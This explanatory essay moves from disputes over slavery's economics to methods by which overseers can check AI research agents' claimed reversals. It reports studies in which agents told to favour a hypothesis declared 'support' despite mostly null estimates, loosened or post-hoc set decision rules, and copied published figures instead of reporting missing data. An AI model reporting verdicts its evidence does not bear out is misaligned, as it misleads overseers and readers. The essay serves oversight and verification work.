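By Fogel and Engerman's index, slave farms produced about 40 per cent more revenue per unit of recorded input than northern farms. In a passage that Thomas Haskell quoted in The New York Review of Books, they attributed the advantage of plantations to "the superior management of planters and the superior quality of black labor". They added that nearly all of it was in a sense due to the workers, because planters' management aimed mainly at improving labour. But the planters' aims are poor evidence of what their management achieved. They also admitted that nobody could yet separate the planters' contribution from the workers'. Elsewhere in the same volume, Fogel and Engerman nevertheless wrote that the average field hand worked harder than his white counterpart, and that slaves had taken on a "Protestant ethic".

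Haskell pointed out that the economist Evsey Domar, who devised this version of the index, had called it the "Residual". It measures the output left unexplained by the labour, land and capital the analyst counted. A good harvest, a high price, longer hours, better organisation and more diligent workers would all raise it, and the total does not show how much each contributed. Haskell therefore argued that the score could be high even if workers were apathetic and committed some sabotage, provided demand for cotton was strong enough.

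David and Temin (1974) explained in *Slavery* why the conclusion fails even for a reader who accepts the index. Fogel and Engerman had argued that racism tainted the many accounts of enslaved people as careless or lazy workers. If they were right, readers should discard those accounts, but doing so provides no evidence that enslaved people worked better than free farmers. David and Temin also noted that writers had described white slaves in antiquity and the Middle Ages in much the same terms, so this prejudice did not depend entirely on race.

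Longer hours could explain part of the lead. David and Temin estimated that the southern climate allowed about 10 per cent more working hours a year than the northern one, and that enslaved people worked 16 to 22 per cent more hours than free southern farm workers. Together these raise the labour input by 28 to 34 per cent. Labour has a weight of 0.58 in the index, so correcting for hours means dividing the slave farms' score by about 1.15 to 1.19 (1.28^0.58 to 1.34^0.58). Their lead falls from 40 per cent to between 18 and 21 per cent. A planter who forces people to work longer gets more cotton from them, but the extra cotton is not evidence that they worked better.

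The formula also implies that, if better labour explained all of Fogel and Engerman's 40 per cent lead, each hand would have had to do the work of 1.79 northern workers (1.79^0.58 ≈ 1.40). Adjusting for hours worked lowers the 1.79 to between 1.33 and 1.39, before any adjustment for the price of cotton or the exceptional harvest of 1859.

David and Temin found a similar problem with a figure that Fogel and Engerman used to show how much freed people disliked gang work. On four Louisiana plantations in 1865 and 1866, gang workers earned 2.1 to 2.4 times as much as sharecroppers, who farmed a plot for a share of the crop. Fogel and Engerman argued that planters could not keep the gang system going even at such wages. But terrible weather had ruined the sharecroppers' earnings in those two years. The high wages also seem to have attracted people, since in May 1866 only 21 per cent of the freed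 workers under federal supervision in Louisiana were sharecroppers, and the rest had wage contracts. A similar ratio, 2.5, underlies the lowest of Hornbeck and Logan's estimates of what slavery cost the enslaved.

### The main text and the technical notes

Critics also charged that the volume for general readers did not follow from the technical one. Haskell said the calculations might be sound, but complained that Fogel and Engerman had not shown readers any reasoning that could justify their conclusions. For example, Fogel and Engerman wrote in the main text that enslaved people did not work more hours per day or more days per year than free farmers, but David and Temin could find no source for this in the chapter's technical notes.

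The main text also compares the efficiency of plantations in the newer and older southern states. It leaves out a finding from the technical tables, that farms without slaves were also more efficient in the newer states than in the older ones. A reader who knew this would have suspected that the difference came from the land, or from how Fogel and Engerman had priced it, before crediting the planters or the people they enslaved.

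Fogel and Engerman anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote in the technical volume that if they had kept to what social science could establish, the book would have been little more than its technical appendix. They went further because they wanted to reinterpret the slave economy as a whole. They warned that two parts of this reinterpretation were especially speculative: slavery's effect on sexual morality, and the role of racial bias in creating the "myth of black incompetence". The warning was honest and fairly specific, but they put it in the volume for specialists.

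They also acknowledged that ideology can affect which side has the burden of proof. They had argued that enslaved people formed stable families largely to meet their own needs, which shifted the burden to anyone who denied it. They thought the new evidence justified the shift. When evidence is thin, however, the side with the burden of proof loses by default. An AI agent can shift the burden in one sentence by reporting that it "found no evidence for the accepted view", even if it found no evidence against that view either.

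### Why people picked more cotton

*Time on the Cross* made slavery look milder than most historians thought. Edward Baptist, a historian at Cornell University, made it look harsher in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014). The amount of cotton an enslaved person picked in a day rose three- or fourfold between 1800 and 1860, and Baptist attributed the rise mainly to torture. Planters gave each person a quota, whipped those who fell short and raised the quota over time, so people learned to pick faster to avoid the whip. Jonathan Pritchett, who studied the New Orleans slave sales, pointed out that Fogel and Engerman had used Bennet Barrow's record of whippings as evidence that whipping was rare, and Baptist had used the same record as evidence that it was common.

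Baptist took his figures on picking mainly from Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who had collected more than 600,000 entries from plantation records, each giving the weight of cotton one person picked in one day. Unlike Baptist, they had argued that the amount picked rose because planters kept adopting improved varieties of cotton, with larger bolls that were much easier to pick.

Both sides accept that picking rose sharply and that violence was pervasive. Olmstead set out his objections in the *Roundtable of Reviews for The Half Has Never Been Told* (Murray, Olmstead and colleagues, 2015), where he called slavery "disgustingly vicious" in both 1800 and 1860. He did not deny that planters whipped people for missing quotas. Eric Hilt, another economist, accepted in The Economic Historian that the threat of whipping probably made people pick faster. The dispute is about why enslaved people picked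 so much more cotton in 1860 than in 1800, when planters were already whipping them.

Olmstead and Rhode rely mainly on a comparison between two kinds of cotton. Picking rates rose for Upland cotton, which planters grew away from the coast, but hardly changed for Sea Island cotton, a separate crop grown on the coasts and islands of Georgia, Florida and South Carolina. Olmstead argued that Sea Island planters had whips too and surely knew what Upland planters were doing, so better methods of torture should have raised picking rates for both crops. Baptist had reprinted the Upland chart without the Sea Island chart that appeared below it. Olmstead added that output per person rose little in rice and tobacco, and that the amount one person picked could vary by 30 per cent or more from day to day. With that much variation, planters would have had to lower quotas regularly as well as raise them,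 which doesn't fit Baptist's account of quotas that only go up.

Baptist told The Chronicle of Higher Education that the comparison ignored a difference in how planters organised work. Sea Island planters used the task system, in which people had a fixed amount to do each day and could stop when they finished. The tasks changed little before emancipation, partly because enslaved communities resisted any increase. Baptist also objected to treating planters as if they had known as much in 1800 about forcing people to work as they did in 1860. He called Olmstead and Rhode naive about their sources, because planters had kept the picking records to measure labour they were extracting by force, not to test seeds.

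Baptist's point about the task system is a good one. The comparison isolates the effect of seeds only if coercion changed in the same way on both kinds of plantation, and he gave a reason to think it did not. The Sea Island evidence is also thin, with 34 plantation averages against 468 for Upland cotton. But his reply shows only that torture could have caused the rise. Tobacco is harder for him to explain, since tobacco planters did not generally use the task system. His point about the purpose of the records is weaker, because a record made for one purpose can still be evidence about something else. Olmstead and Rhode's explanation has more support, though the Sea Island comparison does not prove it.

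Trevon Logan, another reviewer in the roundtable, noted that organisation and brutal punishment can work together, and that people still had to pick the improved cotton at breakneck speed. An invented example shows why this complicates the argument. Suppose that in 1800 a person would pick 25 pounds a day without the threat of whipping and 40 pounds under it, and that by 1860 better cotton has raised these figures to 100 and 160. The threat increases picking by 60 per cent in both years, so it explains none of the fourfold rise. Yet the extra cotton each person picks under threat grows from 15 pounds a day to 60. A historian could truthfully write either that better seeds caused the whole fourfold rise, or that planters were extracting four times as much cotton through violence in 1860 as in 1800.

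Baptist's claim also requires that the threat of torture became more effective over time. Testimony from formerly enslaved people can show that planters raised quotas and whipped people for falling short. It is much weaker evidence of whether people met the higher quotas because of fear or because the bolls were bigger. Plantation records might help if they recorded when a planter adopted a new variety. If seeds mattered most, picking rates should have risen soon afterwards, including among people who had just arrived. After emancipation, free people picking the same varieties should have come close to the rates of 1860 if seeds explain the rise, and fallen well below them if torture does.

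Baptist's explanation of the picking rates is a specific causal claim, and it can be wrong even if the new histories of slavery and capitalism are right that force helped to build modern markets. Some of Baptist's defenders thought the dispute missed the point. The historian Eric Foner called some of the economists "champion nitpickers" and said that errors in handling economic data were almost irrelevant to what these histories were trying to show. That may be true of their broader argument, but such errors can still undermine Baptist's causal claim.

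Public debate also mixed the causal claim with the question of slavery's violence. *The Economist* accused Baptist of exaggerating slavery's brutality on the word of "a few slaves", and apologised after widespread condemnation. Some scholars thought the episode discouraged others from criticising the book, for fear of looking like apologists for slavery. When a claim to overturn consensus combines a well-established moral fact with a disputed cause, the person overseeing the AI can write the two as separate sentences and ask for evidence for each.

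### Agents that changed the verdict

In both of these disputes, people argued for years over what a number meant. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested whether a prompt could change an AI agent's verdict without changing its numbers. Two agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), used the survey data on immigration that human teams had analysed earlier to test the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with one telling it to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". In every run, the agent had to write a plan before analysing anything, carry it out, and then choose between "support", "lack of support" and "not testable".

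| Agent and prompt | Average share of estimates that were significantly negative | Runs with a verdict of "support" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select supportive results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select supportive results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that were supportive rose from 10 to 90 per cent when the prompt asked for supportive results, although about three-quarters of its estimates still did not show a significant negative effect. Claude Code was partly following the prompt, but someone who read only the conclusion would not know about the request.

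"Barely changed" is a fair description of the estimates, but with 20 runs for each prompt, the study could easily have missed a moderate shift. Codex's share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8 to 5.0 per cent. Alizadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the prompt had not steered its choices, but a drop in positive results is a shift towards the hypothesis. Elsewhere they describe the prompt as an instruction to audit an earlier finding of no effect, which is a milder request.

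They attribute Claude Code's verdicts to its committing less often to a decision rule in advance. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, such as declaring support if at least four of six estimates were significantly negative. Only eight did with the other prompt. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule under that prompt ended in support, compared with two of nine under the neutral one.

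This can be only part of the explanation, because three more plans lacked a rule while 16 more runs ended in support. The counts also imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule ended in support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. Some of the rules were easier to satisfy. Only two plans required a certain number of significant results, down from six. One run counted a p-value of 0.10 as support, and another stated its rule only after finding that 16 of 18 effects pointed in the right direction.

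People's conclusions can also diverge from their estimates. In the original study of 73 human teams, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

### Why beliefs moved one set of estimates and not another

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the agent as a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduced support for social policy and who favoured tougher immigration laws. The prompt did not ask for any particular result. The average estimate hardly changed for either agent, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Verdicts of support rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

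Miao and colleagues used the same survey and found that assigned beliefs did change the estimates their agents reported. Several differences in design could explain the conflict.

The most important difference is probably when the agents saw results. Alizadeh's agents had to finish their plans first and were told not to tune the results. Miao's agents saw each round's results before choosing what to try next. The pro- and anti-immigration groups diverged only after the first round, which fits what Alizadeh and colleagues found. But Claude Code ran about 2.6 times as many models as its plans implied, so it still had some room to respond to what it saw.

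The two studies also compared different numbers. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, while Miao and colleagues compared the single result that each agent chose to report. If an agent ran fifty models fairly and then chose the most convenient result to report, that choice would not show up in the average. This difference can't explain the whole conflict either, because the averages of Miao's groups had also diverged by the tenth round.

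Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. If both beliefs shift estimates by the same amount, Alizadeh's comparison should show only half the gap, which is harder to detect with 20 runs. Alizadeh's agents also had to cover all six survey questions and report effects for both the stock of immigrants and new arrivals, while Miao's agents could choose between those two measures. But Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate, so freedom to choose the measure is unlikely to be the main reason the two studies' results differ.

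The studies also used different models. Miao and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 and saw similar gaps with GPT-5.4. Both models are older than those Alizadeh and colleagues used, and Gunsilius and colleagues found no significant belief-matching results with newer models. But Bertran and colleagues, who also fixed the quantity to estimate, found that a stated opinion had only a modest effect on verdicts even with older models. Assigned beliefs may affect newer models less, but model age does not explain all of these results.

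One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would give the same model each of the two beliefs in separate runs, with half the agents carrying out a fixed plan and the other half exploring for ten rounds. They would record every estimate and note which one each agent chose as its headline. If the gap appeared only among the agents that explored, the likely cause would be seeing results. If it appeared only in the headline estimates, the likely cause would be how the agents selected which estimate to report.

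### Deciding in advance what would count

Before the analysis begins, an overseer can write down which results would count for the claim, against it, or neither way. This makes it harder to change the verdict. Without a written rule, analysts often treat any significant result as support and any other result as evidence of no effect.

Suppose an overseer decides that immigration would have to lower support for social policy by at least 0.05 standard deviations to matter. A study's result then counts for the hypothesis if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with its data, lies below −0.05. The result counts against the hypothesis if the whole interval lies above −0.05, and counts neither way if the interval includes −0.05.

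| 95 per cent interval | Statistically significant? | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| −0.09 to −0.06 | Yes | For |
| −0.03 to −0.01 | Yes | Against |
| −0.03 to +0.01 | No | Against |
| −0.10 to +0.02 | No | Neither |

An agent could easily report the second row as support because the effect is negative and significant, but it is too small to matter by the standard the overseer set. A summary would list both of the last two rows as "not significant", but only one is evidence against an effect large enough to matter.

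The rule must also specify how to combine several estimates. Codex's plans became more likely to count a significant negative effect of either the stock or the flow of immigrants as support. If neither has any effect, each test still has a 2.5 per cent chance of producing a significant negative estimate. With two independent tests, the chance of at least one such estimate is 1 − 0.975², or 4.9 per cent, so the looser rule almost doubles the risk of wrongly declaring support without changing the significance threshold.

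Most importantly, the rule has to cover the wording of the claim. Suppose Fogel and Engerman's index had put slave farms 20 per cent behind northern ones. They would probably not have concluded that black workers were inferior. They could have blamed poor soil, worse tools or bad management, perhaps correctly. But if a low index would not have counted against the quality of the workers, a high one should not have counted for it. Writing the rule before anyone knew the result would have exposed this problem and shown what evidence the claim needed, such as how much cotton people picked per hour on similar land with similar plants.

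Claude Code's runs suggest that a rule is not enough if an agent biased toward a particular answer can write it. The overseer should set the rule, or approve it before the agent has seen any results, and somebody else should apply it to the estimates without reading the agent's conclusion. The agent can still argue for a different verdict in a separate paragraph that gives the original rule and explains why it should not apply.

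## How overseers can check a claimed reversal

A rule fixed in advance sets which verdict follows from an estimate, but the overseer still has to decide whether to believe the estimate. The table lists six checks, roughly from least to most work, though the order varies from case to case. Rebuilding a dataset from 200 scanned wills might take an afternoon, while rebuilding one from an unscanned archive could take longer than all the other checks together.

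| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Missing files, invented figures, numbers copied wrongly into the report | Mistakes in the code or data |
| Rebuild the data from the sources | Undisclosed exclusions, misread columns, faulty merges | People who never entered the sources |
| Recheck random codes and links | Common coding errors and false matches | Rare errors, and errors the checker also makes |
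| Read the log of all analyses | Selective reporting within a run | Other runs that nobody handed over |
| Test a prediction on unseen records | Patterns produced by luck or by searching | Biases that old and new records share |
| Commission a second or hostile analysis | Odd choices and rival explanations | Assumptions that both sides share |

### Rerunning the code

Reproduction means recovering a reported result from the original data and methods. The simplest way is to run the original code and compare its output with the published numbers. This has proved expensive. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, cite an average cost of about 365 dollars per study at ten leading economics journals.

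An AI system can now do much of the work of checking whether published results reproduce. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used one to check 384 studies from three political science journals, containing 3,382 statistical models. A language model found the files, repaired the code and chose the next step after a crash, but ordinary programs did all the calculations. Running without a crash was not enough to count as a success, so a separate step rounded each result to the number of decimals printed in the article and checked for an exact match.

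Xu and Yang could get the materials for 251 of the 384 studies in their sample, and 237 of those 251 (94.4 per cent) reproduced fully. The share of all studies that reproduced fully rose from 29.6 per cent before the journals adopted transparency rules to 79.8 per cent afterwards. Nearly all the failures came from missing or restricted data.

Human checkers have had similar success. In SCORE, the project behind Aczel's reanalyses, 91 per cent of papers with shared data and code reproduced at least approximately, and 77 per cent reproduced precisely, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). But data were available for only 24 per cent of the 600 papers SCORE assessed. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, which covered 110 articles from journals that require data and code sharing,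 found that more than 85 per cent of published claims reproduced.

A reversal claim that fails this check deserves suspicion, because about nine in ten published results pass it when the files are available. Passing is much weaker evidence in a claim's favor, because the check doesn't catch wrong inputs. Fogel and Engerman's whipping rate reproduces perfectly even though they divided by the wrong number of enslaved workers.

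Brodeur and colleagues tested reproducing a result separately from finding its mistakes. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce results from a published study, look for errors and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the article, data or code themselves.

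| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People using ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Teams using ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as people working without it, but found fewer than half as many major errors. A major error was one that could have affected the study's conclusions, such as a wrongly constructed variable.

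The 37 per cent figure is out of date, because the teams met in 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) had newer agents attempt 221 tasks from 54 papers without human help. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4 per cent of the tasks right, and got every task right for 78 per cent of the papers. The figures for Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1 and 35.8 per cent, partly because it often could not repair code written for somebody else's computer. Both models are now several versions old. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, the benchmark included only results that people had already reproduced, so the scores measure how well the agents reproduce results, not how reliable social science is.

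The teams that used ChatGPT found fewer major errors, and that gap may take longer to close. The cause could be weak models, but it could also be that people read the code less closely once a tool was running it for them. An overseer who hands reproduction to an agent should still have a person read the code that builds the key variables.

The ten impossible tasks lacked data or code, and the right answer was to report this. Both agents did so every time when they had only the files. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63.3 per cent because it failed to report the missing material in 11 of 30 attempts. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. An overseer should therefore keep the reported results away from the agent that is checking them.

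### Rebuilding the data

Running the original code doesn't test any of the steps that produced the data file. To test those, someone has to rebuild the file from the census pages or court books. This is hard. In SCORE, when researchers had to reconstruct a dataset from public sources, only 38 per cent of papers reproduced approximately and 11 per cent precisely.

Much of the difficulty comes from incomplete descriptions. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents could recreate an analysis from the original data and a description of the methods, without the code or results. They used 48 papers that human checkers had already fully reproduced. Depending on the agent, 78 to 91 per cent of the recreated estimates had the same sign as the originals. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68 per cent of the time. The best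 agent's estimates fell within the original 95 per cent confidence intervals more than 80 per cent of the time.

The largest share of the differences came from papers that left out or misdescribed a step. For example, one paper did not explain how its data coded political parties, so even a human historian working from it would have had to guess. One agent assumed that code 100 meant Democrats and got a worse match than one that correctly assumed 200.

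A successful rebuild is therefore good evidence for a claim, although a failed one is only weak evidence against it. Suppose that one reversal claim in five rests on badly built data, and that sound claims survive a rebuild 38 per cent of the time (a figure borrowed from SCORE) and flawed ones 5 per cent. A failed rebuild then raises the chance that the data are flawed only from 20 to 28 per cent, while a successful one lowers it to 3 per cent.

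An AI agent could make rebuilding much more informative by writing down every rule it used, including routine ones for handling blank ages and duplicate names. A second agent can then rebuild the file from those rules and the page images, and a person can check the page wherever the two files differ.

### Auditing codes and links at random

A full rebuild is often too expensive, but an overseer can check a random sample of entries against the sources. Suppose 100 entries all turn out to be correct. If a share p of the whole dataset were wrong, the chance of 100 clean checks would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives:

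p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The overseer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean checks. Each error found raises the limit:

| Random checks | Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
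| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

Whether 3 per cent is low enough depends on the claim. In the invented arson example, wrongly marking 3 per cent of ordinary cases more than doubled the count. Overseers can first calculate how many errors would make the reversal disappear.

Suppose historians believe that women brought 8 per cent of the civil suits in a certain court. An agent reads 4,000 cases and marks 480 of them, or 12 per cent, as brought by women. For the share to fall back to 8 per cent, a third of those 480 marks, or 160, would have to be wrong. If an overseer checks eight of the 480 at random and finds no mistakes, that is enough to rule out so high an error rate with 95 per cent confidence. If the agent had marked only 340 cases, or 8.5 per cent, 20 mistakes would erase the difference, and the overseer would need to check 50 cases without finding a mistake. The overseer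 doesn't need to check the unmarked cases, because any suits by women that the agent missed would only strengthen the claim.

Auditing links takes few checks when many of them are false. If a quarter are false, as with some of the automated methods that Bailey and colleagues tested, there is a 96 per cent chance that a random sample of eleven will include at least one false link. Recognising a false link is harder. A checker who sees only the two census entries for Paul Coulter and Paul Coater cannot tell whether they are the same man, and needs a birth certificate, an obituary or a family tree.

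The limits in the table also hold only if the checker catches every error. If the checker notices only 80 per cent of them, 100 clean checks put the limit at 3.7 per cent instead of 3. An AI checker built on the same model as the original coder might miss nearly all of the errors that matter, because it would misread the same abbreviation in the same way. The overseer, not the agent, should draw the sample, and should draw it from the whole archive, because a hundred entries from one clerk's volume are little evidence of how accurately the other clerks' entries were coded.

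### Reading the log

Overseers can tell from a complete log whether the agent ran one analysis or a hundred, which they can't tell by auditing the data. If they also have a pool of other analyses, they can calculate an m-value to see whether the reported result is unusual.

Logs also help catch cruder problems. In early versions of their system, Kohler and colleagues found that agents that could see the published results often copied them. The researchers then hid the results and checked for leaks. A program scanned every file and web address that each agent had opened, and another check looked for statistics that the agent had typed in without calculating them. People inspected the suspicious runs.

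A log covers only one run, so an overseer should also start new ones. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 papers. The overall quality of the recreated tables was fairly stable, but about half of the individual estimates differed significantly between runs. If a reversal depends on a single coefficient, three new runs may be enough to show that it appears in some runs but not others. The overseer can learn about earlier runs only by asking or by getting the records from whoever manages the computing account.

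### The sketchbook and the diary

None of these checks can show that a claim is true. But sometimes a claim implies something specific about a source the analyst has not read, and someone can check that source. Humphries did this with the sketchbook whose artist GPT-6.2 Astra identified.

The sketchbook belongs to Yale's Beinecke Library and shows a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. Humphries had been trying to identify the artist since 2022. The model took 22 minutes to name the Vicomte de Chabot, a French nobleman who had served in the British army. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model identified him. According to the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, Chabot left for the interior on 6 June 1808. One of the sketches, of a waterfall at what is now Ottawa, is dated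 8 June.

That made Chabot a reasonable guess, but thousands of people travelled the same route in those years. The model also found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis about refugees from the French Revolution, which cited a diary Chabot had kept on the trip. The model predicted that the diary would prove its hypothesis. Humphries ordered copies from the archives. In the entry for 18 June, Chabot described arriving at Fort St. Joseph and wrote "I made a sketch", followed by a description of the view that appears in the Yale sketchbook, and the handwriting matched too.

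The diary was a good test because it could easily have contradicted the model. It might have shown that Chabot was somewhere else on the dates in the captions, or that his handwriting was different. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 30 per cent chance he was the artist before anyone opened the diary. If he was the artist, the diary would mention a matching sketch half the time, and if he wasn't, it would do so one time in 500. Finding the entry then multiplies the odds by 250, which raises the chance to about 99 per cent.

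Humphries also tried the model on other anonymous sources, and in some cases it offered only qualified guesses, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s latest model cracked a historical mystery*, a repost of a TechCrunch story. Picking the best of several attempts is a kind of search, but it adds little risk of a false match here. Even if ten attempts had all produced wrong names, the chance of at least one passing a test that a wrong name passes one time in 500 is only 2 per cent.

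Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, also named Chabot after about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. Without the diary, Humphries would have had two models that agreed on a name, perhaps because both had read the same line in Frobisher.

### Why most reversals have no diary

The sketchbook is the kind of problem Breen thinks suits AI best, because it had one maker and he could be identified from a single page. A claim that slave farms were more efficient than free ones is about an average over thousands of farms, so one page can't confirm it.

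The rival explanations must also predict different evidence. Ten more plantation diaries would not settle whether rewards or the threat of violence made people work, because either could explain a low number of whippings. New records, such as more New Orleans bills of sale, may also have the same weakness as the old ones. For some questions, the decisive record never existed. For example, nobody in 1859 surveyed enslaved people about why they worked as they did.

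An overseer can often arrange a weaker test by holding back some of the records. The agent gets the records for half of the counties, writes down the direction and rough size of the effect it expects in the others, and only then sees the rest. A finding that came from searching through noise has about a 2.5 per cent chance of being significant again in the predicted direction. The held-back records have to be new to the agent, so newly transcribed volumes are much safer than the well-studied Parker-Gallman farms.

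The held-back sample usually needs to be larger than the first result suggests. SCORE tested findings from 164 papers on new data, and 49 per cent of the papers replicated. The typical correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80 per cent probability takes about 125 records, but detecting one of 0.10 takes about 780. If the true correlation is 0.10, a test on 125 records will detect it about one time in five. An overseer who treats a failed test of that size as a refutation will reject many claims that are exaggerated but not false.

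### Commissioning a second analysis

A second analyst can question choices that every other check leaves unexamined. AI makes a second analysis cheap, but that analysis may not be very independent. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 studies from SCORE, five times each. Where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion in 80 per cent of studies, and its average effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 24 per cent.

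For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with human reanalysts. The model agreed with the original conclusion in 95 per cent of these studies, and the human reanalysts did in 83 per cent. The model's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts'. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the model had instructions to test the claim using the paper, while people could choose their own approach, so the model's closer agreement with the original conclusions need not mean that it was more accurate.

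A checker that leans towards the paper it reviews will favour a reversal claim over the consensus. Removing the methods section may not make the second analysis more independent, since it hardly changed how often the model recovered the original effect when the claim was still in the prompt. An overseer could instead ask a neutral question, such as how output per worker differed between two groups of farms, without supplying the paper or its answer.

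AI systems can also choose which findings a human expert should examine. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) tested this on 20 studies that used SEER, a set of American cancer registries. The system flagged 55 of 579 reproduced findings as possibly sensitive to the choice of analysis. Experts examined ten of the 55 and found that nine were not serious problems and one needed further investigation.

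If one flag in ten is worth pursuing, experts who check the 55 flagged findings would find five or six possible problems, with much less work than reading all 579. But that rate comes from only ten cases, so the true share could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Checking the flags also won't show how many problems the system missed, so the experts should check a random sample of the 524 findings it passed.

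### Setting two AI systems against each other

An agent's report in favour of a reversal is one-sided advice, and the overseer may know much less about the subject than the agent does. One remedy is a debate in which a second AI system argues for the consensus and a person judges.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether AI debate helps people judge claims, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged whether a claim was true, spent three rounds questioning either two AI debaters or one AI adviser, and then judged the claim again. The adviser argued for a side chosen at random. All the debaters and advisers were GPT-4o and could cite sources.

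| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 percentage points, though for the sceptics its advantage over a single adviser could have been due to chance. The worst results came from mainstream judges who started with the right answer and then met an adviser arguing for the wrong one. Only 39.5 per cent of them still had the right answer at the end.

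Those judges were only somewhat more likely to be persuaded of a truth than of a falsehood. Among mainstream judges, 77.5 per cent changed their minds when they started out wrong and the adviser argued for the truth, and 60.5 per cent did when they started out right and the adviser argued for a falsehood. If an agent's report persuades an overseer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the report is right.

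Even after a debate, judges were wrong three times in ten, and they were too confident. Their Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes (lower is better), was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Answering "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25. Current models can argue far better than GPT-4o, which may help the side that is right, the side that is wrong, or both.

Unlike the COVID-19 claims, a dispute about slavery's efficiency may have no known answer. Debate is probably most useful to an overseer for finding things to check. The opposing agent might object that the reversal depends on dropping 300 small farms, or that a clerk's "do." means "ditto" and not a surname. The overseer can check both objections without deciding which agent argued better.

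People can also help decide which claims deserve these more demanding checks. In SCORE, the best human forecasts of whether a finding would replicate were right 76 to 78 per cent of the time, while none of the three automated forecasting methods was consistently effective. Those methods came from a project that began in 2019, so they are a poor guide to today's models. However, specialists forecasting whether a reversal claim will hold up would be judging a challenge to their own beliefs.

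### The overseer's own bias

Reviewers tend to find more faults in a method when they dislike its result. The psychologist Michael Mahoney showed this in the 1970s by sending 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against the versions that contradicted their theoretical views.

Surprising results warrant some extra scrutiny, because when a consensus rests on good evidence, a reversal is more likely than a confirmation to come from a mistake. But checking only the surprising results lets errors through in the rest. Suppose an editor receives 50 AI reanalyses that overturn accepted views and 50 that confirm them, and ten in each group contain a fatal error. The editor checks only the reversals and rejects the ten flawed ones. The journal then publishes 40 sound reversals and 50 confirmations,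 ten of which are flawed. Someone reading the editor's records could also conclude that a fifth of reversals contain fatal errors and no confirmations do, when the error rates are the same.

An overseer can also be biased toward accepting a reversal. A funder who has paid for a hundred agents may want a discovery, and an official may like a finding because it supports a policy. Such an overseer will be tempted to stop checking once the code runs and the numbers match.

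The best remedy is to judge the method before seeing the result. Some journals already do this with registered reports, in which reviewers accept or reject a study's plan before anyone collects the data. Historical data already exist, but an agent can still hand over its sample, coding rules, links and code with every estimate removed. Before anyone opens the results, the overseer writes down which exclusions are acceptable, how many entries to audit and how many errors would be enough to reject the claim.

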